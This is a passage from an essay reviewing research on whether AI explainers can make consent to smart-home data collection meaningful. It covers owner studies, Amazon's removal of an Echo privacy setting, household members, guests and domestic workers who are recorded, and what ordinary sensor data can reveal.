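The owner of a smart speaker may ask an AI explainer about recordings, get an accurate answer and understand it, but informed consent also requires that the owner be able to act on the answer. The speaker records other people in the home too, and they may never have heard the answer.

### Whether knowledge changes what people do

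*Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how owners react when they learn where their devices send data. In the first of its two studies, volunteers ran IoT Inspector, which lists the servers each device contacts, where those servers are and how often the device sends them data. Participants answered questions before seeing the list and again after at least five minutes with it, and they could tick connections they would like to block. Of the 152 people who started, 35 finished.

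Of the 35 people, 28 agreed that most of their expectations had been confirmed, which the researchers counted as a sign of confirmed trust. But 15 of the 35 had begun by disagreeing that their devices kept their best interests in mind, so at least eight people (28 + 15 − 35) had expected poor treatment and said their expectations were confirmed. Their answers probably didn't indicate trust.

People who thought their devices' benefits outweighed the privacy risks were more likely to want to keep using the devices and wanted to block fewer connections. But everyone saw a list, so the study cannot show whether seeing it changed anyone's plans.

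The second study was an experiment with 132 American owners of a smart speaker, television or camera. Each saw an invented analysis presented as that of their own device. It showed the device sending either 90 kilobytes or 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much, to advertising-related servers. On average, the heavier traffic made no significant difference to people's intention to keep using the device or to their view of its benefits and risks. Its effect on that intention may have depended on how committed they were beforehand, but the evidence for this is thin (p = 0.042, in one of six such tests). The experiment compared two amounts of advertising traffic, so it did not test the effect of knowing about the traffic at all, and people can learn little about what the data contain from a count of kilobytes.

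The participants' comments are more informative. Of the 130 who commented, 77 wrote that the practices matched their expectations. Fifteen of them sounded resigned, including one who wrote that people are "almost never given a choice but to accept their terms of service". Another 20 were relieved that the advertisers had received less than they had feared.

Researchers can't judge an explainer by how many owners give up their speakers. Resigned and relieved owners both keep the device, but only the relieved ones have much reason to be content with it. Khatun and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues in which 58% of participants thought their device stored data forever, when the data were discarded after a time. A good explainer would make these people less worried.

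Knowledge seems to matter more before people buy. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, ran an incentive-compatible study, in which participants do best by answering honestly. The 180 participants saw labels that varied five security and privacy features, singly or together, and would pay significantly more for better practices. The premium was largest for cloud storage that did not identify the customer and smallest for replacing passwords with multi-factor authentication, mainly because people found it a nuisance to use.

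A shopper can pay a little more for a better device. The shoppers in the virtual-reality app store, who used privacy mainly to rule apps out, also had other apps to choose from. Khatun and colleagues' participants already owned their devices and could only keep them, stop using them or block some of their traffic. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that having alternatives explains the results, but researchers could test this by giving some people an explanation before they buy a speaker and others the same explanation a month after they buy one.

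### When the company removes the option

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could keep their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud. With the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on, the speaker processed speech itself but still sent Amazon a text transcript, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. Amazon removed the setting on 28 March, saying that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on Amazon's cloud. The change also applied to people who did not want those features, as Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* points out.

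Amazon moved the affected customers to "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, audio leaves the home, and Amazon says it deletes the audio after processing. Customers also lose personalised music, shopping and reminders, because these depend on Voice ID, which needs saved recordings.

Amazon told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the old setting. That is weak evidence that people didn't care. The setting worked on only three models, in the United States and in English, so if Amazon counted all its customers, the share was higher among those who could use it. Many of those eligible customers may never have found the setting. The students in the chatbot experiment ignored privacy settings behind an icon but explored them when shortcuts appeared.

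An explainer could have told these owners about the setting. From 28 March, it would have had to tell them that they could no longer use Alexa without sending recordings to Amazon. An owner who understood this could have scored full marks on a comprehension test both before and after the change, but would have had one fewer option afterwards. Amazon's stated reason for removing the option was the same technology that would make a speaker good at explaining its privacy practices.

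Someone who bought an Echo because of that setting had agreed to something that Amazon later changed. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In the EU, a company that relies on consent must ask again before using data for a new purpose. Even there, moving spoken requests to the cloud might not require fresh consent, because the contract with the user can be the legal basis for processing them.

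Other updates could change a device more. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) gives the examples of a camera that switches from recording movement to recording continuously, or gains facial recognition, without clear notice or renewed consent. In both cases, the owner agreed only to what the camera did before the update.

An assistant that announced such changes could improve on Amazon's email, which was sent two weeks ahead and apparently only to customers who had the old setting switched on. A spoken announcement could also reach the rest of the household. It could be short, since it only has to say that from 28 March the speaker will send recordings to Amazon, even though this household chose not to send them. It should then give the remaining options, such as muting the microphone or returning the device if the company allows it.

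The maker would still decide which changes to announce, and people would stop listening if there were too many announcements. A third-party explainer could compare old and new copies of the policy, but would have no information about which settings a household had chosen. Neither the announcements nor the explainer could bring back an option that the company had withdrawn. That would require a rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as one requiring companies to either keep a privacy setting on devices they have already sold or offer a refund.

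### Whose understanding counts

Smart-home devices also record people who do not own them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* cites a classification that divides these bystanders into people who live with the device, visitors, and people nearby, such as neighbours.

Liu and colleagues checked what 20 brands of video doorbell and camera tell people about bystanders. Eleven clearly acknowledged in their policies that their products could record people other than the customer. None provided a complete way for those people to find out about the recording and object to it. Eight had partial measures, sometimes just an instruction telling the owner to put up a notice or ask for consent.

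Relying on owners to tell guests about their devices' data practices works badly. *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, a study of 200 owners and 100 bystanders, found that most owners did not fully understand these practices and that most bystanders did not expect owners to disclose them. An AI explainer could help owners understand, but they would still have to tell their guests.

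For *You offer privacy like you offer tea*, Marky, Gerber and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 smart-home owners and surveyed 264 people about being guests in smart homes. Guests wanted clear signs that a privacy protection was working, while owners worried about how such signs would look in their living rooms. Seventeen of the 21 owners wanted any protection to take them little effort. Some owners did not want guests to know about every device, particularly security cameras.

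People who live together can also threaten one another's privacy. *LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (2026), drawing on thousands of reviews of 52 speakers and cameras, describes a household in which linked accounts let one person see another's requests to the voice assistant. Some reviewers used cameras to secretly watch relatives or tenants. For a partner in such a home, it may matter more who can open the app than what Amazon does with the recording, yet quizzes on privacy policies mainly cover the company's practices.

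Children have even less say. Shouli and colleagues reviewed 171 papers on smart devices and young people's privacy. They found that companies rarely wrote their terms in language suited to children, and that researchers had done little to establish what children and teenagers know about online privacy. An explainer could answer in simpler words, but the parents would still control the settings.

Domestic workers may understand how a home monitors them and still be unable to refuse. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK. Several had felt unable to turn down a job in a heavily monitored home because they feared losing their income, their visa or future placements. One nanny's contract had not mentioned the cameras in the house. Another worker found a predecessor's data on the employer's smart speaker and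 asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they show that a worker can agree to monitoring while having very little choice.

Being informed could even weaken a worker's position. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compared 30 interviews from Jordan in 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country had passed a data protection law. The law made people more aware of privacy but left it unclear what was allowed inside a home. Households that had once justified monitoring on security grounds now justified it as legal. Migrant domestic workers in Jordan cannot resign or change employers without their employer's written approval. If a smart speaker explained the cameras to such a worker, the employer could cite the explanation as proof of consent.

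### Testing a household instead of a reader

Experiments on notice and choice usually give a notice to one person, who takes a quiz and then makes a choice for themselves. In a shared home, one person may read the notice, another may control the app, and the device may mostly record a third. If the owner in a household of four scores 80% on a quiz and the other three each score 40%, the household's average is 50%, but a study that tested only the owner would report 80%.

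A better trial would assign whole households to an explainer or a label, then question each resident and a regular visitor in private. It would also ask whether those without access to the app had been able to get a setting changed. Such a trial needs more people, because housemates talk to one another and their scores tend to be similar. With m people per household and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the sample must grow by a factor of

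1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three people per household and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so a trial that would need 400 unrelated people per group needs 640.

In *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas* (2022), Thakkar, He and colleagues asked 136 device users and 123 bystanders about four methods of reaching everyone in a home. The table is based on a summary of the results in Thakkar, Huang and Yao's *Informing the Design of Privacy Awareness Mechanisms in Smart Homes* (2022).

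| Method | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard for the whole home | Detailed, with everything in one place | No control over the devices; bystanders felt it broke social norms |
| Phone app | Detailed, and people can check it privately | Bystanders felt it invaded the user's privacy; users worried about security |
| Coloured light | Easy to understand, unobtrusive | Gives little information; a psychological burden for bystanders |
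| Spoken warning | Effortless; spares bystanders a confrontation | Gives little information; annoying and intimidating |

Respondents may have had a poor opinion of spoken notices partly because of the wording. In the demonstration, a speaker announced that the television was collecting a large amount of data that "could be very privacy-invasive", which is alarming but explains almost nothing. An AI explainer could at least answer the obvious follow-up question. The survey also measured people's preferences and did not test their understanding.

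*PrivacyCube* (2024) reports a 14-day test in eight homes. Each household kept a physical cube that displays how the home's devices use data, where everyone can see it. Residents' awareness of privacy rose significantly, and they discussed it with each other. Two weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off, but the result suggests that a notice can start a conversation among residents, which a policy on one person's phone is unlikely to do.

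### A speaker that answers anyone in the room

A smart speaker could inform a visitor better than any of these. A babysitter could ask it, "Do you record me?" without an app, an account or an awkward talk with the parents. Neighbours would still be left out. In Britain, Mary Fairhurst had to go to court over a neighbour's Ring cameras, which could pick up sound from up to 20 metres away. She won in 2021.

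A speaker that answers anyone's questions may reveal things about the people who live there. It can safely tell a visitor that it sends audio after hearing the wake word. But if the visitor asks what it recorded this morning, a full answer could include a resident's question about a rash. The speaker would need to give general answers to everyone and share the household's data only with people who can prove who they are, for instance with a code on their phone.

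Conversation makes that boundary harder to maintain. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, considers a case where one person tells a shared assistant something in private and another asks about it hours later. The paper rejects a simple voice check because it would require either registering everyone's voice or keeping each person's history entirely separate, which would make the assistant less useful to share. Registering a guest's voice also means collecting more data about the guest. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), models with access to several users' profiles were better at matching information to the right person, but also made more use of information that nobody had revealed in the shared conversation.

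If a babysitter asks a smart speaker about privacy and the speaker adds her question to the household's history, the parents can read it later. A babysitter who fears for her job therefore has good reason not to ask. A speaker meant to inform visitors should keep general privacy questions out of the history that the owner can see, and tell visitors that it does. Its designers would also have to decide whether it should tell guests about a camera that the host would rather not mention. The guest's claim to know seems stronger than the host's claim to secrecy, at least for a camera in the same room, but a company that sells speakers to hosts may decide otherwise.

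### What ordinary sensor data reveal

An explainer that covers only recordings would miss the devices people worry about least. Zheng and colleagues found that the owners they interviewed saw little risk in lights and thermostats, and they cite separate interviews with 15 smart-home residents that found similar gaps.

The inferences are simple. A smart plug might record a kettle's power use every minute, and a smart bulb might record when someone turns it on or off. After a few weeks, a program could work out that the bedroom light usually goes off at 11:10 and the kettle comes on at 6:40. A morning without the kettle suggests that someone has slept late or gone away, and several in a row make a trip more likely. The company's policy could accurately describe all of this as "usage data".

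An explainer asked "Can this plug tell when I'm asleep?" has to keep apart three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- What data leave the home, which it can take from the policy or a record of the device's traffic.
- What data of that kind can reveal, which it can take from published research on similar sensors.
- Whether this company draws that conclusion, which it can know only if the company has disclosed it or someone has found out. Iqbal and colleagues, for example, whom Khatun and colleagues cite, found that Amazon used people's interactions with its speaker to learn their interests for advertising.

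A good answer would be that the plug sends a reading every minute, that these readings can reveal when people get up, and that the company has not disclosed whether it uses them to infer this. There would be no basis for answering that the company tracks sleep, and answering that the policy doesn't mention sleep would be true but falsely reassuring.

Even a sound inference is uncertain. Take a home that is empty 20% of the time, and a program that correctly flags 90% of the empty hours but also flags 10% of the occupied ones (these figures are invented). The share of flagged hours when the home really is empty is

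(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The program would be wrong about nearly a third of the hours it flagged, but weeks of data could still show a burglar when the family is usually out. An explainer should give a figure like this only if it comes from a study of a similar device, because a language model can easily produce a plausible number without any such study.

Wrong inferences can do harm too. In interviews by He and colleagues, some workers feared that employers would use a camera's automatic alerts to judge them, for example by how quickly they responded when it detected a baby crying. One felt that the camera was watching "what kind of person I am, not just what I do". An explanation of what a device can infer should therefore include how often its inferences are wrong, if anyone has measured this.

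Researchers could test explainers with pairs of similar devices, such as one plug that reports its power use every minute and another that reports only a monthly total. Only the first could reveal when someone gets up. They would count missed and invented inferences separately, since an explainer that always answered "possibly" would miss nothing but still be useless. Developers could reduce both kinds of error by having the explainer use a checked list of what each type of sensor can reveal, instead of the model's general knowledge. The list would need regular updates and could not cover what a company might learn by combining the plug's readings with data bought elsewhere.
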